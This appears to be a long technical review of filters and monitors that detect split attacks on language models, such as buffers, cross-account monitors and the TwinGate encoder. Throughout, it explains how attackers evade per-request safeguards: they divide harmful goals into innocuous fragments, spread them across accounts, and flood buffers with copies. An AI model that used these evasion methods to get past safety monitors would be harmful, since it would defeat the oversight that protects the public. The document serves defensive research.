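The buffer depends on judging how harmful each request looks on its own, and fragments are designed to defeat that judgement. Brown and colleagues are fairly open about this dependence. They assume that harmful requests, judged one at a time, will on average look more harmful than most of the harmless requests around them.

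Under the same bell curves, the trained scorer (AUC 0.76) would rank each fragment among the top 30 of 400 requests about a third of the time. A rolling window of 30 would contain a randomly placed fragment only 7.5% of the time, so the buffer does much better. But if the account sent four fragments, the buffer would keep between one and two of them on average. The untrained Llama Guard (AUC 0.60) would rank each fragment in the top 30 only about 14% of the time.

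The simulated users make split attacks look easier to detect than they are. A harmful user with 400 requests sends about 200 harmful ones, but the study divided a question into about a dozen fragments at most, so the history must mix fragments of many questions. The classifier can flag this user for asking many worrying things, without identifying any particular plan. An attacker with one goal would leave far less evidence. The experiment supports the claim that suspicion accumulates across an account, but it is weaker evidence that a filter can recognise which requests belong together.

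Heavy use could also cause false alarms. If one harmless request in 100 gets a high score, an account with 100 requests has about one high-scoring request in its buffer, while an account with 3,000 has about 30, enough to fill the buffer. The simulation stopped at 400 requests, so it didn't test a busy programmer or a company whose staff share an account.

### Other ways to keep a history

Brown and colleagues needed a buffer because long histories didn't fit into their classifier. Newer models can read far more, so a provider could give one of them an account's full log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared the full log with a buffer, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26 attacks spread over sessions and 28 harmless histories, 14 of which resembled attacks in structure. After another model had reworded sessions that gave the attacks away, Sonnet caught 13 attacks from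 the full log and 19 from a ranked buffer with room for 50 messages. It wrongly flagged seven of the 14 attack-like histories with the full log and three with the buffer.

The longest log used about 133,000 of a possible million tokens, so Sonnet had room for every log, but it still did worse when given more messages. This resembles the dilution that other researchers found within conversations. The buffer's selection of messages probably wasn't the only reason for the difference, though, because the histories averaged only about 22 messages and most would have fitted into the buffer entirely. The buffer also merged similar messages and changed their order, and Sonnet received different instructions with it. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, presents the test as large enough to show only broad patterns.

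Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a buffer that ignores apparent harm and keeps the 20 messages whose embeddings are most similar to descriptions of known attack components. They compared it with judging each session separately and with their own method, Magnet, which does not use a limited buffer. In Magnet, a language model reads the assistant's replies from each session and marks the components they contain on an expert-written list. Magnet then combines the lists from all of a user's sessions and flags the user once they have obtained a set fraction of an attack's components. Repeating a request does not increase this fraction, and new messages do not displace components already recorded.

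The test had 336 histories. If half were attacks, as the balanced design implies, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Combining a user's sessions clearly helped. Magnet's lead of five attacks over the buffer is too small to show that Magnet is better in general. The attacks also had just two goals, for which experts could write the lists in advance. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the method can't detect a kind of attack that nobody has listed.

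Their next experiment gives a better reason to worry about buffers. They repeated the messages of one attack session to see whether the copies would crowd out the rest. The buffer's recall per attack was 59% without repetition and 71% with 15 copies, but fell to 44% with 20. The drop makes sense because 20 copies of one high-scoring message can fill all 20 places. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%. Removing exact duplicates, as the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* does, would be a simple fix, but reworded copies could still take up space.

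Adding harmless sessions, by contrast, had little effect on any of the three methods. This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, but the two studies used different harmless material. Isak and Dressman drew much of theirs from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which rarely resemble part of an attack. Brown and colleagues used questions close to the attack's subject, which can take up places in the buffer that the attack's fragments would otherwise fill. Dilution is therefore likely to matter most for people who work in the field the attacker is asking about.

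### When one person has several accounts

In all these account-level tests, the filter has one person's complete history, which it would lack if the attacker used several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or login tokens, which are harder to replace than a username. Like the identity checks that Brown and colleagues consider, such links would make the attack more expensive, but they would also cause some problems for people who want privacy or have no accepted documents.

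Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the service can't link the requests. They used 91 programming tasks that models refuse when requested whole, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that an attacker would need. A filter was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten filtering policies either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. One policy was given exact information about which piece of code each request would provide, so better recognition of content would not have solved the problem. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

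Sun and colleagues made the test deliberately severe by rotating which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that wording could never identify the attacker. Real attackers may be less careful. The researchers also found a case in which accounts still help. If honest people who need the same things use established accounts, while an attacker uses new ones and can't retry, the service can be stricter with newcomers with little effect on everyone else. That advantage disappears if many honest users are new too or the attacker can keep trying.

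*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, also with Brown as lead author, describes a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47% per conversation. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

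## Training an encoder to group fragments by purpose

A filter that compares each request with everyone's earlier requests has to infer from the text which ones came from the same source, whereas a filter that tracks a conversation or an account already has that information. A general-purpose encoder is poorly suited to this because it mostly groups texts by subject. TwinGate, which Sun, Li and colleagues published in April 2026, uses an encoder trained to give fragments of the same harmful goal similar embeddings, even when their wording and subjects differ. The filter blocks a new request if its embedding is too close to that of any earlier request, except that a near-repeat gets the same decision as the request it repeats.

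Such an encoder still reads one text at a time, so it can't separate a fraudster from an honest applicant who sends the same request. At best, it can learn which harmful plans a request might belong to. It can place a request for a reference from an invented manager close to a question about databases, because both would help someone get a job under a false name. But it will also place an honest applicant's question about databases close to the reference request if the wording is similar.

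### The training data

Sun, Li and colleagues built a collection of more than 3.62 million requests. They had several language models divide 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless goals into fragments, and they added 603,842 undivided harmless requests.

It is important that the models divided harmless goals as well as harmful ones. If they had divided only harmful goals, the encoder could have appeared to detect harm when it had only learned to recognise the style in which the models write fragments.

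The researchers split the collection by goal, so all the fragments of a test goal were new to the encoder. If they had split it by fragment, the encoder could have trained on half of a plan and recognised the other half in the test. But a test goal could still involve the same kind of harm as a training goal. For example, the training set could include a plan to get a remote job at a bank under a false name, and the test set could include the same plan for a software company.

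Each harmful goal has its own label, which it shares with all its fragments, whichever model wrote them. If one model divides the job fraud into résumés and references, and another divides it into cover letters and interview answers, all of these requests get the same label. The encoder therefore has to find something they have in common besides the habits of one splitting model.

### The loss

TwinGate's encoder starts from DeBERTaV3, a general language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Two small added layers turn its output into an embedding, which the encoder scales to length 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings are badly arranged.

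The loss is adapted from one that Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced for image recognition in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Training works through small batches of examples. In their method, each picture in the batch takes a turn as the anchor, the item from whose position the loss measures similarity. Other pictures of the same class are its positives and attract it, while the remaining pictures are its negatives and repel it. For one anchor *i*, the loss is

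*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ/τ)]

In TwinGate, the symbols have these meanings:

- *z*ᵢ is the embedding of the anchor, a harmful request. Because all embeddings have length 1, the product *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ is simply their cosine similarity.
- *P*(*i*) is the set of positives, the other texts in the batch with the same goal label, and |*P*(*i*)| is their number. The first sum runs over each positive *p* in this set.
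- The second sum runs over every item *j* in the batch except the anchor. It includes the positives, fragments of other harmful goals and harmless requests.
- τ is the temperature, a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the positive's share of the total. Training can raise this share by moving the positive closer to the anchor or by moving everything else away.

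Suppose the anchor is the fraudster's request for a reference from an invented manager, and the only positive in the batch is the request for a résumé for "Boris". The batch also contains a teacher's request for help with a student's recommendation letter and somebody's request for a pasta recipe. With τ = 0.1, the loss might change like this:

| | Similarity before | exp(similarity/τ) | Similarity after | exp(similarity/τ) |
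|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé for "Boris" (positive) | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.9 | 8,103.1 |
| Recommendation letter (harmless) | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Pasta recipe (harmless) | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Positive's share | | 72.7% | | 99.9% |
| Loss | | 0.32 | | 0.001 |

Before training, the recommendation letter has 26.8% of the total and the recipe has 0.5%. The push on each negative is proportional to its share, so the letter gets about 55 times as strong a push as the recipe. At a temperature of 1, the ratio would be only 1.5. Khosla and colleagues show that their loss concentrates on difficult examples in this way, so there is no need to search for them separately. This suits TwinGate because the teacher's letter is the request the filter is most likely to mistake for part of the fraud.

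Likewise, the loss pulls hardest on the positives farthest from the anchor. When there are several positives, they share the total, so the loss can't fall to zero. With two positives at 0.9 in this example, it would be about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even though the arrangement is just as good.

### Why harmless requests only repel

Khosla and colleagues add up the loss with every item as the anchor. TwinGate uses only the *M* harmful texts in the batch as anchors:

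*L* = (1/*M*) Σᵢ *L*ᵢ

A harmless request therefore appears only in the denominator of the loss, never as an anchor or a positive, and training pushes the embeddings of harmful requests away from it. Sun, Li and colleagues call this asymmetric contrastive learning.

Training pulls together only the fragments of harmful goals because TwinGate treats closeness between embeddings as evidence of an attack. Someone planning a wedding, for example, might ask about a venue, a menu and a seating plan. If training also pulled the fragments of harmless goals together, those requests would have neighbouring embeddings, and TwinGate could block the request for a seating plan.

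Pulling all harmless requests into one large group would cause a different problem, because when most of a batch belongs to one class, the embeddings of both classes collapse into nearly the same place. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Tale of Two Classes*. They trained encoders with the symmetric loss on pictures from two classes, then tested how well a simple classifier could separate the classes using the embeddings. On plants, accuracy was 93.7% when the classes were equally common in training, but 54.4% when one class made up 1% of the pictures, where guessing would have given 50%.

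Their remedy was to apply the class labels only to the rare class, which raised the 54.4% to 85.4%. This is good independent support for TwinGate's asymmetry, but the result comes from images with two classes, and TwinGate has thousands of separate harmful goals.

The two methods also treat the common class differently. In Mildenberger and colleagues' version, each common picture is still an anchor. The loss pulls it toward an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from everything else, so the common pictures spread out. TwinGate has no such term. Sun, Li and colleagues write that the harmless requests' structure stays "intact", but the loss doesn't ensure this because it never compares two harmless requests. They could drift close together during training without raising the loss, and the filter might then block some of them. Using a reworded copy of each harmless request as its positive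 might prevent this, but the published ablations don't test this.

### The undivided goal as a meeting point

The fragments of a plan may have so little in common that it is hard for the encoder to connect them directly. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore include the undivided goal in training, with the same label as its fragments. A cover letter has little to do with a question about databases, but both relate fairly clearly to the sentence "get a remote job under a false identity". As training pulls each fragment towards that sentence, the fragments also move closer to each other.

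The researchers explain this with the triangle inequality, the rule that two points near a third point can't be far from each other. Cosine similarity doesn't obey the ordinary form of the rule, but Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived one that it does obey. If fragments *x* and *y* have similarities *a* and *b* to the goal, then

cos(*x*, *y*) ≥ *ab* − √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

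If both fragments have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal, their similarity to each other is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. If both have a similarity of 0.7, the bound falls to 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the fragments may not be similar to each other at all. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 could rely on the bound only if both fragments had a similarity of at least about 0.95 to the goal.

Schubert also gives an upper limit, which replaces the minus sign with a plus. If two fragments each have a similarity of 0.7 to the undivided goal, their similarity to each other can therefore be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, with 0.49 in the middle. The undivided goal makes it easier to bring the fragments together, but it guarantees that they are close to each other only if training pulls both very near to it. The loss also pulls the fragments towards each other directly, so the method doesn't rely on this guarantee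 alone.

Sun, Li and colleagues used the undivided goals only in training, not in the test, because a real attacker who divides a goal never sends it whole.

### Near-duplicates and the make-up of a batch

Some requests are almost identical but have different labels. For example, both remote-job plans might include a request for a database administrator's cover letter. The loss would push these two requests apart because they serve different goals, while pulling each towards the rest of its own plan. The encoder can hardly do this when the texts are nearly the same.

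To avoid the conflict, Sun, Li and colleagues removed training texts whose embeddings were very similar according to a second, untrained encoder. This also makes training more like deployment, where the same second encoder catches near-repeats before the trained one affects the decision. They report that pruning the data improved recall at the same false-positive rate.

Research on search engines gives a reason to expect this. Search encoders also learn from matching and non-matching texts, and the data often mislabel relevant passages as non-matching. According to *ARHN* (2026), these passages can produce conflicting training signals and make training less stable. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to find these passages and relabel them as matches, which consistently improved the search encoders.

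The comparison is limited because those labels were wrong, while many of TwinGate's are right. An honest applicant's request for a cover letter is harmless, even if a fraudster sends nearly the same words. Removing one of the two requests makes training smoother, but it doesn't teach the encoder to tell the two people apart.

The researchers also put fragments of at least two harmful goals in every batch, together with harmless requests. With only one harmful goal per batch, the encoder could reach a low loss by moving every harmful text to the same place, far from the harmless ones. But if a batch contains an anchor, one positive and two fragments of another harmful goal, putting all four in the same place gives the positive at most a third of the total, so the loss is at least 1.10. Separating the two goals can bring the loss close to zero.

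The result is quite different from the detector that Qiu and Li trained for conversations, whose first training phase treats any two harmful texts as a match. That is reasonable for a detector that looks for harm in the text it receives. TwinGate needs finer groups because its fragments look harmless, and a single group for everything an attacker could use would include many ordinary requests.

### Removing one part at a time

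Sun, Li and colleagues tested how much each of these choices mattered by changing one at a time. They plotted recall per harmful goal against the false-positive rate per request. With all the choices in place, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

When they replaced the asymmetric loss with a symmetric one, performance fell sharply. They conclude that pulling related fragments together isn't enough and that the encoder also needs the one-sided push. But they don't make clear whether this version gave each harmless goal its own group or put all harmless requests in one. Separate groups would make people like the wedding planner look suspicious, while a single group could cause the collapse that Mildenberger and colleagues found. Either problem could explain the result, but each would need a different fix.

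To test the contrastive training, Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with DeBERTaV2-XLarge, a model with nearly a billion parameters, and didn't train it any further. The results were much worse, which they take to show that similarity of meaning is "fundamentally incapable" of connecting the fragments of an attack. That conclusion is too strong, because DeBERTaV2-XLarge was a poor baseline. It learned to fill in missing words, and without further training the cosine similarity of its embeddings is a crude measure of meaning. An encoder built for comparing texts would have been fairer. Liao and colleagues tested a small encoder of this kind, and it found most of the related fragments without any training on attacks.

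Leaving the undivided goals out of training also made the filter substantially worse. They make up at most 8,681 of the 3.62 million texts in the collection, so their effect must come from their role in training rather than the amount of data they add. This is probably the most informative ablation, because it changes only the training data, not the loss or the model.

In the last of these tests, the researchers removed all the fragments written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the splitting models, from the training data, then tested the filter only on attacks that this model had split. Performance fell only slightly, so the encoder had evidently learned more than the writing habits of particular models, which is what the shared labels were meant to achieve.

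### Symmetric training for a different filter

Although the symmetric version collapsed, Liao and colleagues successfully used symmetric training to produce IntentAlign-MiniLM, a version of the small encoder MiniLM. Each batch contains pairs of fragments, and both fragments in a pair come from the same goal. Training pulls the two together and pushes them away from the fragments of all other goals, whether the goals are harmful or harmless.

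The researchers tested the encoder on 334 goals that were not in its training data, half of them harmful. Training raised MiniLM's share of related fragments among the ten nearest texts from 69% to 77%, and from 53% to 65% for reworded fragments. Qwen3-Embedding, a general encoder more than 25 times as large, scored 59% on the reworded fragments, so training for purpose helped more than a larger model did.

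Ordinary contrastive training on the original data raised the figure for reworded fragments from 53.0% to 59.2%, about half of the total improvement. Adding reworded fragments and 600 more harmful goals to the training data brought it to 62.5%. A version of the loss that compares each fragment with more of the others in the batch brought it to 64.9%.

The encoder can safely place requests that share a harmless goal close together, because closeness alone doesn't lead to a block. The encoder only fetches related requests, and a language model judges them. Grouping harmless requests well also helps the language model identify their innocent purpose. For example, if the encoder fetches requests about a venue, a menu and a seating plan, the language model can identify that someone is planning a wedding.

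Better grouping also improved the final decision. When Llama 3.1 8B was given five fetched requests, recall per fragment was 68.9% with the original MiniLM and 76.5% with the trained version, while precision fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.2%. When the researchers supplied five random fragments known to come from the same goal, recall was 77.5% and precision was 94.9%. These results don't set an upper limit, because some fragments reveal more about the goal than others and the selection was random. With three requests instead of five, recall was slightly higher with the trained encoder's choices (66.0%) than with the known fragments (64.8%). The drawback of this design is that a language model has to process several texts for every new request, which TwinGate avoids.

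Even the trained encoder was less accurate when similar requests came from different goals. Liao and colleagues mixed the test fragments with 50,000 real user queries, and for 95.7% of fragments the nearest text came from the same goal. This fell to 77.2% when they added, for each fragment tested, five very similar ones from other goals. The test was particularly hard for this encoder because the researchers had used it to choose the similar fragments, but it still outperformed the four others they tried.

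The encoders had much more trouble matching harmful fragments than harmless ones. When the researchers also added 24 competing goals, the five encoders correctly matched 51% to 62% of harmful fragments and 88% to 96% of harmless ones. Perhaps the harmful goals in the collection resemble each other more. If so, some of the errors are unimportant for a filter, because it can still make the right decision when a fragment of one fraud is matched with a fragment of another. An error matters more when the nearest text comes from someone with an innocent purpose.

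### What the data leave uncertain

TwinGate's collection is large, but its harmful fragments are less varied than you would expect from its size, because the several models that wrote them all worked within one attack framework. The test with the unseen splitting model kept the same general procedure. It therefore gives good evidence that the encoder can cope with another model in that framework, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a different procedure or a person who divides a task by hand. A fraudster who asks for things as the need arises may produce quite different fragments from a program that plans them in advance.

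Sun, Li and colleagues also kept only the divisions that succeeded. This is reasonable, because fragments that don't combine into anything harmful would be misleading examples of an attack. But whether a division succeeds depends on the model that answers, and a recorded attack that works on one model often fails on another. Some of the discarded divisions might therefore work against a different model, and the encoder was not trained on them. A real attacker also sends many requests that lead nowhere, and the collection gives little evidence of where the encoder would place those.

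The choice of harmless requests probably matters more for ordinary users. The researchers screened these requests with a guard model, a safety filter that judges each text on its own, and removed the ones it flagged. Public chat collections contain some real attacks, and using those as harmless examples would train the encoder to group attacks with harmless requests. But the screening also removes many legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poisons. The encoder then gets little training in separating such requests from harmful ones, and a test on similarly screened requests will show a lower false-positive rate than the filter would have among nurses and novelists.

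Removing near-duplicates from the whole collection, including the test set, has a similar effect. If a fraudster and an honest applicant ask for almost the same cover letter, only one of the two requests is likely to remain. The test then largely lacks the cases in which an innocent person is most likely to be mistaken for an attacker.

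## Telling fragments of one plan from requests on the same topic

Even if an encoder places related fragments close together, closeness alone doesn't show that two requests belong to one plan, since two strangers may have asked the same popular question. TwinGate tells these cases apart by pairing the trained encoder with a frozen general-purpose encoder, which Sun, Li and colleagues didn't train any further. The frozen encoder's embeddings reflect the literal meaning of a text.

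TwinGate stores both embeddings of every request it processes, along with its verdict. For a new request with frozen embedding *s* and trained embedding *z*, it computes

*m*₁ = maxⱼ (*s* · *s*ⱼ) and *m*₂ = maxⱼ (*z* · *z*ⱼ)

where *j* runs over all the stored requests, so *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the highest cosine similarities to any earlier request. The decision has two steps:

1. If *m*₁ is above a repeat threshold, TwinGate treats the request as a repeat and copies the verdict on the earlier one, whatever *m*₂ is.
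2. Otherwise, it blocks the request if *m*₂ is above a plan threshold and passes it if not.

TwinGate needs the frozen encoder because the trained encoder gives two identical texts a similarity of 1, which is above any useful threshold. Without the frozen encoder as a first step, TwinGate would block the second person to ask for a popular recipe.

In the second step, any close neighbour among earlier requests counts as a match. TwinGate doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful, or even whether it was blocked. This rule is much cruder than the description by Sun, Li and colleagues, who call a match a sign that the request belongs to an established cluster of harmful fragments. The filter therefore relies entirely on the trained encoder to keep harmless requests away from each other, which the training loss does nothing to ensure.

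### Five requests to one service

Suppose the repeat threshold is 0.95, the plan threshold is 0.80, and a service with an empty store receives five requests. The similarities in this example are invented, and each is between a request and the earlier request most similar to it.

| Request, in order | Sender | Frozen similarity | Trained similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference from an invented manager | Fraudster | – | – | Pass |
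| 2. Question about notice periods | Honest applicant | 0.40 | 0.30 | Pass |
| 3. Interview answer about databases | Fraudster, on a new account | 0.35 | 0.86 (to request 1) | Block |
| 4. Practice question about databases | Second honest applicant | 0.90 (to request 3) | 0.91 (to request 3) | Block |
| 5. Almost the same practice question | Third honest applicant | 0.97 (to request 4) | Not used | Block, copied from request 4 |

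TwinGate is meant to catch requests like request 3. On the surface, the request has little in common with the invented reference, but the trained encoder has learned that the two can serve the same fraud. The new account makes no difference because TwinGate doesn't use account information.

Request 4 is a false alarm caused by topical overlap. The second applicant is honestly preparing for an interview, but the question resembles the fraudster's, though not closely enough to count as a repeat. The third applicant then asks nearly the same question as the second and is wrongly blocked too, because TwinGate treats it as a repeat. TwinGate doesn't use the trained encoder's score for the third applicant's request, so a low score couldn't have prevented the block.

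The verdicts also depend on the order in which requests arrive, even if neither applicant changes their wording. If request 4 had come before request 3, its closest neighbour under the trained encoder might have been request 1, with a similarity of 0.78, and it would have passed. The filter would then have copied that verdict to request 5.

Copying verdicts to repeated requests doesn't necessarily raise the average false-positive rate. If TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2% of distinct harmless requests, and popular requests are no more likely to be among them, it also wrongly blocks about 0.2% of all harmless requests, repeats included. But the errors fall unevenly, because a wrongly blocked question stays blocked for everyone who asks it. TwinGate has no step that reconsiders a stored verdict. Copying can also wrongly let requests through, since a fraudster's request for a cover letter gets the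 same verdict as the honest request it repeats.

### One match or several

When the first fragment of a plan arrives, TwinGate's store contains nothing else from that plan to compare it with, so the fragment passes unless it is close to somebody else's earlier request. The second fragment is the earliest that TwinGate can link to the plan.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested whether the filter should wait for more evidence. They required one, two or three earlier requests to score above the plan threshold, and kept the false-positive rate below 0.2% of harmless requests in each case. They tested only one way of splitting each harmful goal.

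| Matches required | Recall per harmful goal | Average position of the first blocked fragment | Earliest possible position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 | 2 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 | 3 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 | 4 |

The attacker receives an average of 1.65 answers before the first block when TwinGate requires one match, and 3.11 when it requires three. These averages presumably leave out the plans that TwinGate never caught, in which the attacker receives every answer.

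The fall in recall to 51% may be due more to the length of the plans than to the quality of the evidence. A filter that requires three matches can't catch a plan with three fragments, because the last fragment has only two earlier ones to match. The whole collection has about 11.6 fragments per goal, or nearly four from each of the three models that divided the goals. That average comes mostly from harmless goals, but if the harmful plans were about as long, the filter could act only on the last fragment of a typical plan, and never on a shorter plan. Results might be quite different for attacks with a dozen fragments.

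Sun, Li and colleagues require only one match, partly for speed. They say that requiring more would mean keeping complicated counters for millions of anonymous users. This isn't convincing, because the filter could require two or three matches by checking the second or third highest similarity in its store, without recording who sent each request. Their other reason, that waiting for more matches gives the attacker more answers, is much better.

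Requiring two matches would have helped the honest applicants in the example. Request 4 matched request 3 (0.91) but fell just short of matching request 1 (0.78), so it would have passed, and the filter would have copied that decision to request 5. The fraudster's interview answer would also have passed, since it had only one match. The published comparison doesn't show how many fewer people would be wrongly flagged if the filter required a second match, because it holds the false-positive rate below the same limit in all three cases.

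### Results on the test stream

For the main test, Sun, Li and colleagues fed TwinGate a stream of requests that mixed fragments of harmful goals with harmless traffic. TwinGate had to classify each request before receiving the next. The researchers had already chosen the two thresholds on separate data by trying combinations and keeping the pair with the highest recall within a limit on false positives.

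The test set was a tenth of the collection, so it had roughly 870 harmful goals. TwinGate caught just over 76% of them, which means about 200 went through without a single block. It wrongly flagged less than 0.2% of harmless requests.

The researchers compared TwinGate with three other filters:

- Llama Guard 3, which judges one request at a time.
- Intent-FT, a model trained to recognise the intent behind a single request.
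- Window Monitor, which keeps a fixed window of recent requests and looks for suspicious patterns in it.

Llama Guard and Intent-FT had much lower recall than TwinGate at the same false-positive rate. This is expected, because the attack framework had selected fragments that look harmless on their own. Llama Guard even had an advantage on part of the harmless traffic, because the researchers had screened it with a version of Llama Guard.

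Window Monitor had fairly competitive recall, but it wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall. The comparison is rather unfair because the method comes from work on single conversations, where every request in the window is from one person. In anonymous traffic, the window fills with requests from unrelated people, which would be hard for even a good monitor to interpret. The result is strong evidence against running a conversation monitor unchanged on pooled traffic, but weaker evidence about the best way to use a history.

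When Sun, Li and colleagues removed the frozen encoder and used the trained one for every decision, the trade-off between recall and false positives became significantly worse. This is a little surprising, because they had removed exact copies and texts with heavily overlapping wording from the test set. The frozen encoder was probably finding requests with the same meaning in different words.

Real traffic has many more repeats than the test did, so the frozen encoder should matter far more there. For the same reason, the test can't show how much copied errors harm people like the third applicant.

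### A test with the same topic on both sides

In August 2026, the same lead author published a stricter test of whether TwinGate recognises a plan or only a topic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues included the public version of TwinGate in their test on unlinkable identities, in which honest people ask for the same pieces of code that an attacker needs.

TwinGate blocked nothing when held to both of that test's limits on false alarms. Settings that met only the 1% limit on harmless requests for the same code blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary requests.

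Part of the trouble was how the test fed text to the encoders. The adapted version used only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the median attack request had 1,303, so the encoders received about 5% of it. Nearly all of the matching harmless requests shared a standard introduction, which made up more than half of the text the encoders received from them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues removed the introduction, raised the limit to 512 tokens and replaced an approximate search of the store with an exact one.

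After these repairs, TwinGate's score separated the attack requests from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.78 per request. Against harmless requests for the same code, the AUC was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. The score therefore carried a good deal of information about which kind of code a request would produce, but none about whether someone would combine the answer with others to do harm.

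The second result also holds for the other seven scores the researchers tested. With the shared introduction deleted, those scores had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54 on the same comparison, even though several came from language models that also read earlier requests.

Even after the repairs, TwinGate blocked nothing within the limits. Practically every programming request had a similarity of at least 0.999 to some earlier one, and no threshold can separate requests that all have almost the same score. The researchers used long programming requests, while TwinGate's harmful training data came from general safety tests, so the encoders may have been poorly suited to the test. The result doesn't overturn the 76% recall on TwinGate's own collection, but it makes it hard to assume that a provider could install the public version on different traffic and get similar results.

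### Leaving the verdict to a language model

The filter in the example blocked the honest applicants because of closeness alone. The cross-account monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, like Liao and colleagues' design, uses closeness only to choose which earlier texts to compare. A language model makes the decision, and the monitor calls it only if a request looks suspicious or its cluster contains several moderately suspicious entries from other sessions.

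Under this design, an honest question about databases could still end up in the fraudster's cluster, but the language model would then read it instead of the filter blocking it automatically. The model could distinguish someone practising for an interview from someone inventing managers.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attack campaigns, at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09% per conversation. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75.0%, at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. The researchers say the advantage of looking across accounts narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. These figures can't be compared directly with TwinGate's, because they are based on conversations instead of single requests and come from agents carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

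The design had its own version of the inherited block, because ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms. This emerged during two months of trials with people trying to defeat the system. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious entries. That seems a more promising way to handle old mistakes than copying them, though it still relies on the language model to classify innocent requests correctly.

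A language model also can't recover information that the requests don't contain. Sun, Zhao and colleagues adapted this design for their test, using a small model as the judge, and it also blocked nothing within the limits. A stronger judge might have done better against ordinary attackers, but the matching requests would have been just as hard for it.

### Speed and the limits of memory

TwinGate's main advantage over a language model is that it needs less compute. Each of its encoders has about 400 million parameters and processes a request once. Sun, Li and colleagues ran the system on four GPUs, the processors that language models run on. Two GPUs held the encoders, and the other two each held one encoder's stored embeddings.

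With a million requests stored, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 new requests a second, 99% of them in under 300 milliseconds. The three other filters, which use models with seven or eight billion parameters, handled at most about 200 requests a second on the same four GPUs. TwinGate can also run while the main language model is processing the user's request, so most users needn't notice any delay.

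Searching the store took little time compared with running the encoders. At a steady 1,000 requests a second, the delay barely changed as the store grew from one million to six million requests. At seven million, the GPU's 40 gigabytes of memory were full, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds.

Six million requests is only 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, and just under an hour at TwinGate's full speed. The job fraudster's requests for a cover letter on Monday and interview answers on Thursday would be much too far apart to be in memory together. Storing three days of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, or about 259 million requests, would take 44 such GPUs for each encoder's embeddings. Sun, Li and colleagues note that existing database systems can spread a store over more machines, but that keeping everything indefinitely would be impractical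 and bad for privacy.

When the store is full, TwinGate merges sufficiently similar entries into one representative embedding. It also records when each entry last matched a new request and discards the entries that have gone longest without a match. A fragment can therefore stay in the store for a long time if related requests keep arriving.

To test this, the researchers placed the fragments of each harmful goal as far apart in the stream as possible, then limited the store to a fraction of the requests. They measured the area under the curve of recall against false positives, relative to a store with no limit. This relative area stayed high with room for 25% of the requests, fell noticeably at 15% and fell severely at 10%.

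The 25% is a share of a finite test, but a real service keeps receiving requests. If six million entries can replace 24 million, the memory covers 6 hours and 40 minutes instead of 100 minutes, which is useful but still too short to connect a request on Monday with one on Thursday. Real traffic might allow more merging, because it contains many repeats and the test data contained none.

Merging also causes a problem with copied verdicts. If TwinGate wrongly blocks a popular question, the stored entry gets a new match every time someone asks that question, so the wrong blocks that affect the most people are the least likely to expire. The paper doesn't specify which verdict a merged entry keeps if TwinGate passed some of the original requests and blocked others.

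A larger store also produces more accidental matches. The researchers measured the delay with millions of stored requests, but the accuracy test had only about 362,000 requests, so the average request came after about 181,000 others. If all the false alarms were accidental matches and their number grew with the size of the store, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would rise to about 6% with six million entries and the same thresholds. This is a rough upper estimate, since some false alarms come from fragments of the same harmless goal and wouldn't increase this way.

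### Attackers who respond to the filter

Sun, Li and colleagues also tested TwinGate against live attackers. An automated attacker succeeded in about 99% of cases without the filter and about 9% with it. The strongest attacker they tried, which had full knowledge of the system, succeeded in 18%. More attempts did not meaningfully change any of these rates.

Only 9% of live attacks succeeded, even though TwinGate missed nearly a quarter of the goals in the recorded stream. The researchers attribute this difference to the many requests a live attacker sends that lead nowhere, which TwinGate also stores. Each failed attempt adds another embedding near the harmful goal, making the next fragment easier to match. A replay of successful attacks can't show this benefit of storing every request.

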